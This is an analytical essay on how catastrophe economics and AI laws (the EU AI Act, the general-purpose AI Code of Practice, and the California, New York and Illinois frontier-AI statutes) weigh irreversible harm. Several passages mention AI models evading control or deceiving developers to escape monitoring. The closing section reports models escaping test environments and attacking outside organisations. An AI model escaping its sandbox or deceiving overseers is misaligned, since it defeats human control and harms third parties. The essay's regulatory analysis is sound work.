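The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that extreme losses can overwhelm a cost–benefit analysis even when analysts assign probabilities. His argument starts from uncertainty about the probability distribution itself. An analyst who doesn't know how widely outcomes spread has to average over narrow and wide distributions. The average has a "fatter tail" than a distribution with a known, moderate spread, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely. More data does not remove the problem.

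How much the tail matters depends on whether probability falls faster than harm grows. Suppose that each time people's consumption halves, an extra euro becomes worth four times as much to them. If each further halving is five times less likely than the one before, each adds four-fifths as much as the last to the expected value of an extra euro, and the total is finite. If each is three times less likely, it adds four-thirds as much as the last, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman proved a general result of this type, which he called the "dismal theorem".

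An analyst can restore a finite answer by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some floor. But the answer then depends on the floor, and nobody has data that could settle which floor is right. In the example with no limit, a floor at about a thousandth of today's consumption (ten halvings) gives a total of 68 times the contribution of the no-loss case, while a floor at about a millionth (twenty halvings) gives roughly 1,260 times.

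The climate economist William Nordhaus (2010) objects that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. The example supports this, since changing "three times less likely" to "five times" makes the problem disappear. Weitzman (2011) replied that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular formalism. He seems right to fall back on those ideas, because an analysis can depend heavily on guesses about extreme outcomes even if its total is finite.

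Critics of such reasoning also worry that tiny probabilities of vast losses will dominate every decision. If any imaginable disaster counts, a large enough one can justify any precaution, but opponents can imagine an equally large disaster that the precaution would cause. Gardiner answers that only realistic threats should count. This is sensible, but deciding which threats are realistic requires a rough judgement about probability, and the people who must make it say they cannot estimate probabilities.

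Weitzman's argument depends on how large a loss could be and how little we know about it, so a vast loss that lasted twenty years could raise the same problem as a permanent one. Permanence makes the problem worse mainly by prolonging the loss and by preventing people from correcting course once they learn how bad things are.

### The argument from ruin

The argument that relies most directly on permanence comes from the probability theorist Nassim Taleb and four co-authors, in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read et al., 2014). They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and cannot keep playing. They give two reasons for treating ruin differently from other harm.

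One argument for giving permanence extra weight is that small risks add up when they are repeated. A 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin sounds acceptable once, but taking it 10,000 times brings a 63 per cent chance of ruin, and taking it 50,000 times raises the chance above 99 per cent. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

Their other reason is duration. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts. On this measure, destruction that lasts forever is an infinite harm, so any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

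They apply the principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system, such as the global ecosystem, and use ordinary cost–benefit analysis elsewhere. They argue that it covers genetically modified crops, which spread and interbreed with wild plants, but not vaccines or small amounts of nuclear power, whose failures stay local. Where the principle applies, whoever proposes an action has to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

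The restriction gives Taleb and colleagues a good reply to the charge that precaution would paralyse everyone. When a pedestrian crosses the road at the wrong moment, only the pedestrian dies, and others may learn from the mistake. Taleb and colleagues accept innovation by trial and error as long as no single error can destroy the whole system. They also warn against elaborate interventions to prevent ruin, because these may create new risks of it.

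The mathematics supports less than they claim. Ruin becomes certain only if the exposures continue indefinitely and the risk does not shrink fast enough. A society that learns to make a technology safer can therefore avoid the gambler's certain ruin. If the first exposure carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 1 in 5,000.

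The harm is infinite only if whatever is lost would otherwise have lasted for ever. If humanity faces a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from natural causes each year, its expected future is about a million years, which is very long but finite. Also, if both acting and not acting carry some chance of ruin, both have infinite expected harm and the calculation can't rank them. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, since life has survived billions of years of natural variation. But sorting risks into "practically zero" and "genuine" still requires judging probabilities.

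Probability theory also cannot show that a particular technology threatens ruin. Taleb and colleagues compare biologists who defend modified crops to carpenters who claim authority over roulette because they understand the table. The comparison assumes that the crops are a gamble like roulette, but biologists are best placed to judge whether they are. Ten years later, Sunstein says modified crops and nuclear energy look "badly out of date" as examples, and notes that restricting the crops could deprive very poor people of cheap food.

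The sound part of the argument, that averages are a poor guide for anyone who could not continue after a loss, doesn't need infinity.

### When a separate weight counts the same thing twice

The double-counting objection is strongest when the assessment is ideal. If the severity figure covers the harm's full duration and every irreplaceable loss, and the analysis includes the option to wait, the result already reflects permanence. In the deployment example, an analyst can compare 13 with 18, or can subtract the quasi-option value of 15 from the 10-point advantage of deploying now over waiting without learning. Both methods put deploying now 5 points behind waiting. Subtracting 15 from 13 and then comparing the result with 18 would count the value of learning twice.

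Regulators rarely have such an assessment. A five-level severity scale may put ten-year damage and permanent damage in the same top level, and a monetary scale may have no way to value the loss of a species. It is best to improve the scale. Where that is impractical, regulators can ask separately whether the harm is permanent, which recovers information the scale leaves out. This risks some double-counting, but that seems acceptable when the harm is large.

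It also makes sense to ask about permanence separately when a decision is hard to reverse and useful evidence is likely to arrive before the harm would. The appropriate response is then often a delay, a small trial or a reliable way to withdraw, rather than a permanently higher risk class. This reason for caution ends once the evidence arrives, even if the harm would still be permanent.

A loss that would ruin whoever bears it can deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known and there is nothing left to learn.

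## Does the EU AI Act count reversibility when it classifies AI systems?

The EU AI Act mentions reversibility once in its rules for classifying AI systems, as one of eleven criteria in Article 7(2) that the European Commission must consider when it changes the list of high-risk uses. Companies that classify their own systems don't have to consider it. The criterion, as worded, also has the same result for every use the Commission could add.

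Most of the rules discussed here do not apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendment also narrowed one way a system can be classed as high-risk and added two bans. It did not change the definition of risk, the exemption for listed uses, the Article 7(2) criteria or the duty to manage risk.

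### The definition of risk and the bans

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The definition doesn't mention how long a harm lasts or whether it can be repaired, and it gives no formula for combining probability and severity. Gasiola and colleagues found no method of calculation in the Act's impact assessment or the Commission's later guidelines either. Most systems can be classified without a calculation, because their class comes from lists that lawmakers drew up.

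Article 5 contains the bans. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of images to build face-recognition databases. None of the bans depends on whether the harm is permanent, though some depend partly on probability. For example, the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities covers systems that cause significant harm or are "reasonably likely" to cause it.

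The permanence of harm seems to have influenced the newest bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. In explaining the ban on non-consensual images, the European Parliament and Council cited "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms". But the test for a general-purpose image generator is whether such output is foreseeable and reproducible, and whether the provider has adequate safeguards, so an authority does not have to consider how long the harm lasts.

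Only lawmakers can change Article 5's list of banned practices, which the European Commission reviews every year. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets two conditions for recommending a new ban: a practice not already listed must undermine EU values or rights, and other EU laws must leave a gap. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, and set the idea aside for monitoring.

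### Two routes to the high-risk class

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Whether harm is permanent can therefore affect the classification only through the product law, as it may for medical devices.

The 2026 amendment clarified that systems used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. It sets no minimum probability for such a failure, so a system whose failure would be disastrous but very rare can still count as a safety component. The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

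Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Each area contains specific uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. A system intended for one of these uses starts in the high-risk class, no matter how unlikely the harm is.

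### The exemption that providers assess themselves

A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if the system poses no "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act ties this exemption to four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
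- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

A provider who claims the exemption doesn't have to apply anything like the reversibility criterion, though it may count permanence as part of severity. Suppose a tool summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the cases. The provider could argue that the tool only prepares an assessment. If the summary leaves out a crucial sentence, officials might deport someone who is then killed. An authority could reply that the summary influences decisions because officials rely on it, but the dispute would be about the tool's role, and the permanence of a death would not settle it.

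The provider must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The original Act required the entry to include a short summary of the provider's grounds, but the amendment deleted that requirement. The entry still shows outsiders which condition the provider relied on, but not its reasons for relying on it.

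This self-assessment gives providers a reason for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. A provider whose system escapes the high-risk class avoids the duties that come with it, so the provider gains by choosing the estimate that makes harm look least likely. The four conditions limit this somewhat because they concern the system's task. Providers have more freedom when they estimate a high-risk system's risks under Article 9 or judge whether a ban that mentions likely harm applies to them.

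The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret Article 6 and give practical examples. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that they are not binding, though it expects national authorities to follow them. The guidelines can therefore influence how providers understand "significant risk", but they cannot add a legal duty to consider reversibility. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

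### What the reversibility criterion does

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. The Commission uses the eleven criteria in Article 7(2) to help judge whether the risk is that great.

Criterion (i) in *Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available. Under this criterion, the Commission must not treat an outcome as easy to correct or reverse if it harms people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

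With this addition, the Commission can barely use the criterion to distinguish one use from another. It can add a use only if the use threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and every outcome that harms any of these counts as not easily reversible. Suppose the Commission is considering two tools. One sometimes delays a welfare payment by a week, and the other sometimes causes officials to send a refugee back to be killed. Both outcomes harm fundamental rights, so neither counts as easily reversible. Comparing the tools with existing uses does not help, because the harms from those uses also count as not easily reversible.

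The drafters may have made the addition to protect people. Without it, a company could argue that a wrongful refusal is a minor matter because a court can overturn it. The addition also prevents the Commission from justifying a use's removal from the list by saying that officials can easily correct the errors. The criterion therefore counts slightly towards classifying every use as high-risk, and by the same amount whether or not the harms are permanent.

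The Commission could still distinguish a harm that people can reverse only with great effort from one that nobody can reverse, because the criterion uses the word "easily" and refers to the "extent" of reversibility. It could also count permanence under criterion (f), which covers the intensity of a harm and the number of people it affects. But nothing requires the Commission to do either, and none of the criteria has an assigned weight. Reversibility is a listed factor, but if everything else is equal, the legal presumption treats a harm the same way whether or not people can undo it.

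Criterion (k) requires the Commission to consider whether EU law already provides effective redress, excluding claims for damages. The case for listing a use may therefore be weaker if its victims can get their position restored than if they can only sue for money. This criterion comes closer to measuring recoverability than criterion (i) does, but it concerns legal remedies, which cannot reverse a death.

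Several other criteria give more weight to common harms than to rare ones. The Commission must consider how widely people use a system, how many people it could affect, and whether it has already caused harm. "Significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm also count if reports or documented allegations support them. For a harm with no past cases, such concerns may be the only evidence available.

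### Who applies the criterion, and has anyone used it?

Only the Commission applies Article 7(2). It changes the list through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The amended Act grants this power for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews it automatically unless either institution objects. But Article 7 applies only from December 2027, so it is unclear whether the Commission could change the list before then.

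The Commission does not appear to have used the power. It published its first yearly review of the list in May 2026. Many governments told the Commission they saw no need for changes, and seven confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that the high-risk rules did not yet apply, so nobody had experience with them.

In the review, the European Commission's summary of the Article 7(2) criteria mentions the system's purpose, its likely use, the data and the extent of harm, but does not name reversibility, which is also one of the criteria. The Commission claims some discretion in applying them. To justify a new entry, it wants a "demonstrable and comparable risk", not merely public concern or a new technology.

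It is hard for a rare harm to meet that standard. The Commission consulted governments and the public, and it also searched databases of AI incidents. These databases can include a hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants, but they have no entry for a disaster that has not happened yet. If the Commission treats the lack of entries as evidence of low risk, it makes the same mistake as an assessor who sees no accidents in 1,000 runs and concludes that the probability is zero.

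### Is the Act severity-first?

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act handles improbable, severe harms better than its definition of risk suggests. They consider three readings of the word "combination" in that definition.

On the expected-risk reading, a system is high-risk if its expected harm exceeds some threshold. Gasiola and colleagues think this reading fits the Act badly because it can leave out improbable but extreme harms and doesn't account for a system's purpose.

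On the balancing reading, a regulator weighs the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and how much it would cost, then chooses the lowest class that keeps the balance acceptable. This reading explains some exceptions. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion may be just as great in those cases. However, the calculation still uses expected risk to measure harm, so balancing alone also fails to account for whether the harm is reversible.

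On the severity-first reading, a regulator sets a minimum severity and estimates probabilities only for systems that exceed it. The order matters when staff are scarce. In the earlier example, a regulator that starts with severity will examine system B, whose loss is rare but enormous, and might never get to system A, whose loss is frequent but much smaller. A regulator that starts with probability will do the opposite.

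Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. They point out that the ban on police use of live face recognition in public places does not depend on the probability of harm. Where a ban does mention likely harm, they treat assessing likelihood as a second step after judging severity. They also argue that Annex III lists only uses with severe impacts, and that a low probability of harm can then matter through the exemption in Article 6(3).

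The face-recognition ban is weak evidence of how the Act treats severe harms that almost never happen, because the harm it addresses is nearly certain. Police who scan every face in a square intrude on the privacy of everyone there.

The argument from Annex III is better, because a use listed there is high-risk without any estimate of probability. The exemption's four conditions concern the kind of task a system performs. As worded, they don't let a provider whose system controls a power grid leave the high-risk class just by showing that a disaster is very unlikely. The Act may therefore be stricter than Gasiola and colleagues suggest, since they describe the exemption as a way out for systems that are unlikely to cause harm.

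A severity-first approach also depends on how severity is measured. Gasiola and colleagues note that violations of rights are often intangible, that victims may judge them differently from outsiders, and that their effects can be hard to trace. Such harms are hard to express in money. For example, an EU court awarded one person €400 after the Commission unlawfully sent their data outside the EU. Nobody can be sure of getting such data back, so a permanent harm can look small when measured in euros. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, by the priorities that court decisions reveal. Some of the scales they cite include a harm's duration, which would account for permanence, but the Act does not require such a scale.

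Critics deny that the Act is risk-based. They argue that lawmakers chose the listed uses through political bargaining, with little evidence of actual harm, and never explained how the criteria led to the original list. Classification depends on the type of use, so a harmless tool can count as high-risk while a dangerous one with an unlisted use does not. The critics also complain that the Act hardly weighs benefits. Article 7(2) does include benefits, but only as one of eleven criteria, and providers do not weigh them when classifying their own systems. The critics want classes based on evidence and on the concrete risks and benefits of each use.

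The critics' description of the lists seems right and is compatible with much of what Gasiola and colleagues observe. Lawmakers may have listed the uses they considered most serious without estimating probabilities, which is severity-first in a loose sense. But the critics' remedy could weaken protection against rare permanent harms. If regulators classified each system by the measured probability and severity of its harms, the water and power systems that are now automatically high-risk could drop to a lower class because their disasters are so improbable. Requiring evidence of past harm would have the same effect.

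### Managing risk after classification

Probability matters more once a system is classified as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider to identify and estimate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks and take measures against them. The provider must then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

The article sets no numerical limit and does not mention permanence. A provider could use a method that puts severity first, but it could also multiply likelihood and severity ranks on a matrix and accept a risk of disaster because the product is low. Official standards might narrow this choice. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

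Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output. This helps if someone notices a mistaken decision before it takes effect. The article does not require that the consequences be reversible, and it applies only to systems already classified as high-risk.

### One permanent harm in two uses

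Suppose a private water company stores treated drinking water in a natural aquifer. An AI safety component stops the flow if it detects contamination. Nearby, a factory uses AI software to decide when to release treated wastewater into the ground. Each system has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of letting through a chemical that would make the aquifer permanently undrinkable. Neither system is part of a product covered by the Act's product route.

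| Step | Water company | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Banned under Article 5? | No | No |
| High-risk as a regulated product? | No | No |
| Listed in Annex III? | Yes, as a safety component in water supply | No |
| Exempt under Article 6(3)? | No, because the task is more than procedural or preparatory | Does not arise |
| Class | High-risk | Minimal risk |
| Must the provider manage risk under Article 9? | Yes | No |

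The two systems threaten the same aquifer with the same probability, but only the water company's system is high-risk. Neither the probability nor the permanence of the harm affects this classification. The factory's software would still be outside the list if it had a 1 in 10 chance of ruining the aquifer each year, and the water company's component would still be high-risk if its chance were 1 in a billion. Both systems would also keep their classifications if engineers could clean the aquifer within a week.

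The factory's software is not classified as high-risk because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses is closed. Environmental law still applies to the factory's discharges, but the Act does not require anyone to assess what the software might do.

The Commission probably could not fix this by adding the factory's software to Annex III. A new use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas, and an ordinary factory's wastewater is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. Only the Parliament and the Council can add an area. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must report on whether new areas are needed.

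If the software did fall within an existing area, the probability of harm would matter, because the Commission would have to show that the risk was at least as great as that from listed uses. A 1 in 100,000 chance with no past incidents would count against adding the software. The permanence of the damage would add little to the case for inclusion, because criterion (i) would treat it like any other harm to health.

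An unlikely harm can also be neglected at the water company, even though its system is high-risk. The provider might estimate the residual risk under Article 9, find the expected harm small and decide that no further safeguard is worthwhile. This would be a failure of risk management rather than of classification, and authorities could challenge it.

The new timetable creates another gap. The high-risk rules will not cover a system that was already on the market when they begin to apply, unless its design changes significantly. According to the amendment's recitals, if a provider has lawfully sold one unit before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private operators have no such deadline. If the provider first sold its component in November 2027, the water company could install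 an identical one in 2035 without the provider ever having to carry out an Article 9 assessment.

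## How do laws for the most capable AI models treat irreversible harm?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Providers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists irreversibility among the things to consider when identifying risks but does not specify how it should affect the decision to release a model. In the rules on reporting accidents, however, the word "irreversible" shortens one deadline and limits which accidents count.

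### Which models carry systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The definition sets no minimum probability and doesn't mention permanence.

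A permanent harm can therefore fall outside the definition of systemic risk. If one factory follows a model's bad advice and permanently ruins an aquifer, the harm is probably not systemic, because it doesn't spread.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 2024 text presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It could mention reversibility in that argument, but the Act gives reversibility no particular weight.

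### From identifying a risk to accepting it

Providers in this class must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code, which came out in July 2025, and the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

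A chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the assessment of systemic risks into identifying them, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. Irreversibility appears at the identification stage. Appendix 1.2.2 lists six "contributing characteristics" of systemic risks, and one of them is "difficult or impossible to reverse". It covers both permanent changes and those that would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy. The other five are that a risk grows with capability, grows with reach, moves fast, sets off further risks, or lets a few people do disproportionate damage. The appendix does not assign weights to the six characteristics.

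Irreversibility doesn't affect whether a provider must examine the gravest risks, because every signatory must assess four specified ones: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Irreversibility could matter more for risks outside this list, such as damage to the environment or concentration of power, where the provider has to judge whether the risk is systemic.

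The provider then estimates the probability and severity of each risk. The Code's examples of a suitable format include a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and another that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. In both, permanence can count only as part of severity. A recital directs signatories who are in doubt about Appendix 1 to interpret it in light of probability and severity, the same two factors the Act uses in its general definition of risk.

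Under Measure 4.1, which governs risk acceptance, the provider must define measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks. These tiers must be based on the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. They may also draw on the model's tendencies, risk estimates or "other suitable metrics". The measure doesn't mention reversibility, though a provider could include it as one of these other metrics.

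Reversibility is a listed factor, and the provider must still take the information from identification and analysis into account when it decides. But the provider chooses how much reversibility affects the decision. Suppose a model could help attackers take a hospital's computers offline for a week, or help them destroy its patient records along with every backup. If the provider gives both harms the same probability and severity, it can put them in the same tier with the same safeguards, even after noting that nobody could restore the records.

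Tiers based on capability have an advantage for rare harms because a low probability can't lower a model's tier, as it can lower a score on a risk matrix. For example, a tier might begin where a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. A model that can do this reaches the tier whether the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The provider can still consider probability when deciding whether the risk in that tier is acceptable.

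The acceptance decision must also include a safety margin that suits the risk and allows for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. The Code could sensibly demand more caution about permanent harms here, but it leaves the size of the margin to the provider. Its recital on the precautionary principle stresses risks for which scientific data are lacking, whether or not the harm would be permanent.

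GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion in evaluating and documenting biological risks, which makes their assessments difficult to compare. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers do not have to disclose their choices about what "safe" means or when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal these choices without dictating them. A question about whether harms could be permanent would fit well in this taxonomy and would at least show which providers had considered the issue.

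The Code deals more with whether a provider can reverse its own *decision*. If a risk turns out to be unacceptable, the provider must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. These measures work for a model that runs on the provider's own servers. Once the provider has published the model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, anybody may hold a copy, and a recall can't reach every copy. The Code's examples of safety measures include holding the parameters back at first and widening access gradually as evidence comes in. The economists' argument for keeping a choice open supports this approach, but a provider may choose other measures.

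### When "irreversible" decides what gets reported

The Act also requires companies to report "serious incidents", and here irreversibility is a class boundary. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
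- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 sets incident-reporting deadlines for providers of high-risk systems, whose duties have not yet taken effect. Providers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report under Article 55, and Measure 9.3 of the Code sets similar deadlines for its signatories. Both sets of deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident or of its model's involvement.

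| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Measure 9.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | 15 days |

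Article 73 also sets a two-day limit for serious incidents that harm people's collective interests across several EU countries.

Providers must report an infrastructure disruption 13 days sooner than most other serious harms, but only a disruption that is both serious and irreversible qualifies. Suppose an AI system that balances a power grid fails and blacks out a region for four days before engineers fully restore service. Because the damage was reversed, the blackout is not an infrastructure disruption under Article 3(49), however serious it was. The provider would have to report it only if it also caused one of the other harms, such as the death of a patient whose ventilator lost power.

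The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) confirms this reading for high-risk systems, but it interprets "irreversible" loosely. Its signs of irreversibility include:

- contamination of water, soil or air;
- the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore;
- damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure;
- the loss of a rail junction or substation that would take years to replace.

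Treating the loss of a substation as irreversible seems reasonable for a reporting rule even if engineers can replace it in three years, which isn't irreversible in the ordinary sense, because the people who depend on it will be without it for a long time. The guidance also advises providers to file an initial report if they can't tell after two days whether the disruption is irreversible, which removes much of the incentive to delay reporting. However, the guidance isn't binding law, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists it as a draft.

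The NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law, narrows the gap. It requires operators of essential services to report incidents that cause or could cause severe disruption, whether or not the effects are permanent. The authorities would therefore probably hear about the four-day blackout from the power company, but they might not get the AI provider's account of what its system did.

That account could matter because a repairable failure is sometimes a warning of an irreparable one. Engineers might restart a substation nine hours after the grid software shuts it down by mistake, but the same error on a hotter day might burn out the transformer. The OECD's definitions, which the Commission tries to follow, have a lower class called an "AI incident" that includes any disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Act does not require anyone to report events in that class. The Code is somewhat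 better because it also covers a "near miss", defined as a situation that could have become a serious incident. A near miss can oblige a signatory to update its safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but the Code sets no fixed deadline for that update.

The order of the deadlines is also odd if permanence is supposed to determine urgency. A death is as permanent as any harm, yet the provider has ten days to report it. A fast report can't undo an irreversible disruption, though it can warn others who use the same system. If engineers can reverse the disruption, a fast report might also bring help and shorten it.

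Reversibility matters less elsewhere in the draft guidance. Both temporary and permanent impairments of the body can count as serious harm to health. Permanence is one of several factors in judging whether damage to property or the environment is serious. For fundamental rights, the guidance would limit reports to significant interference "on a large scale", so a provider might not have to report a single wrongful deportation even if the person could never return.

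The Code requires an incident report to describe the harm and the victims, but not to state whether the harm is reversible. A signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, which means taking measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to deal with any related systemic risk. If nobody can rectify the harm, the signatory only has to deal with the systemic risk, so the updates could end sooner than they would for damage that takes a year to repair.

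### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American states have instead set fixed thresholds for catastrophe. *California SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train the most powerful models. A State Assembly committee analysis calls it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Large developers must report certain incidents and publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk.

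The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades its developer's or user's control.

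New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally had its own definition. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that amendments brought the law closer to California's. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same thresholds as California's, 50 people and $1 billion. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

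The California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk mention neither duration nor reversibility. They still capture some permanent harms, because deaths are permanent and lasting property damage usually costs more than repairable damage. But under their thresholds, an attack that seriously injures 51 people, all of whom recover, is large enough to count, while one that kills 50 is not, unless it also seriously injures others or destroys enough property.

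The table compares how these laws would treat five harms. It assumes that a model covered by all the laws caused each harm in one of the ways the American definitions require.

| Harm | Serious incident under EU rules? | Above the California and New York thresholds? |
|---|---|---|
| A four-day blackout with no injuries or damage | Not as an infrastructure disruption | No |
| Destruction of a key substation worth $300 million, which takes three years to replace | Yes, within 2 days | No |
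| 200 deaths over ten years in separate incidents | Yes, within 10 days for each death | No |
| Extinction of a wild insect with no market value | Probably, as serious environmental harm, within 15 days | No |
| $1.2 billion of damage to warehouses, all rebuilt within two years | Probably, as serious property harm, within 15 days | Yes |

The slow harm doesn't meet the American test because no single incident affects more than 50 people. The insect's extinction doesn't meet it because nobody owned the insect, and lowering the dollar threshold wouldn't change that. The EU definition is broader, but slow harms fit it badly too. The deadline starts running only once a provider knows that its model was involved, and people may take years to connect a gradual decline with a particular model.

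Lawmakers had good reasons to use numerical thresholds. A company can check a count of injuries more easily than it can decide whether an ecosystem will recover, and the duties that follow are mostly to publish and report. But a developer can write a framework that satisfies the statute without considering harms the definition leaves out, even though leaving them out doesn't make them lawful.

The definition addresses probability with the words "foreseeable and material" but gives no figure. A developer could therefore argue that a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of disaster is not material, and a regulator could reply that materiality depends on how bad the disaster would be. The approach otherwise puts severity first, but it doesn't distinguish a huge permanent loss from a huge loss that can be reversed.

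The American laws also require reports of some smaller harms. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that a "critical safety incident" in New York includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Developers must report such incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, a developer in New York must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California has the same rule. This shortest deadline applies while there is still time to prevent a permanent harm, so it seems better targeted than the EU's two-day limit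 for disruptions that are already irreversible.

### Enforcement so far

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, request corrective measures and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

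The first real test concerns two incidents from the summer. In July, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office sent both companies information requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

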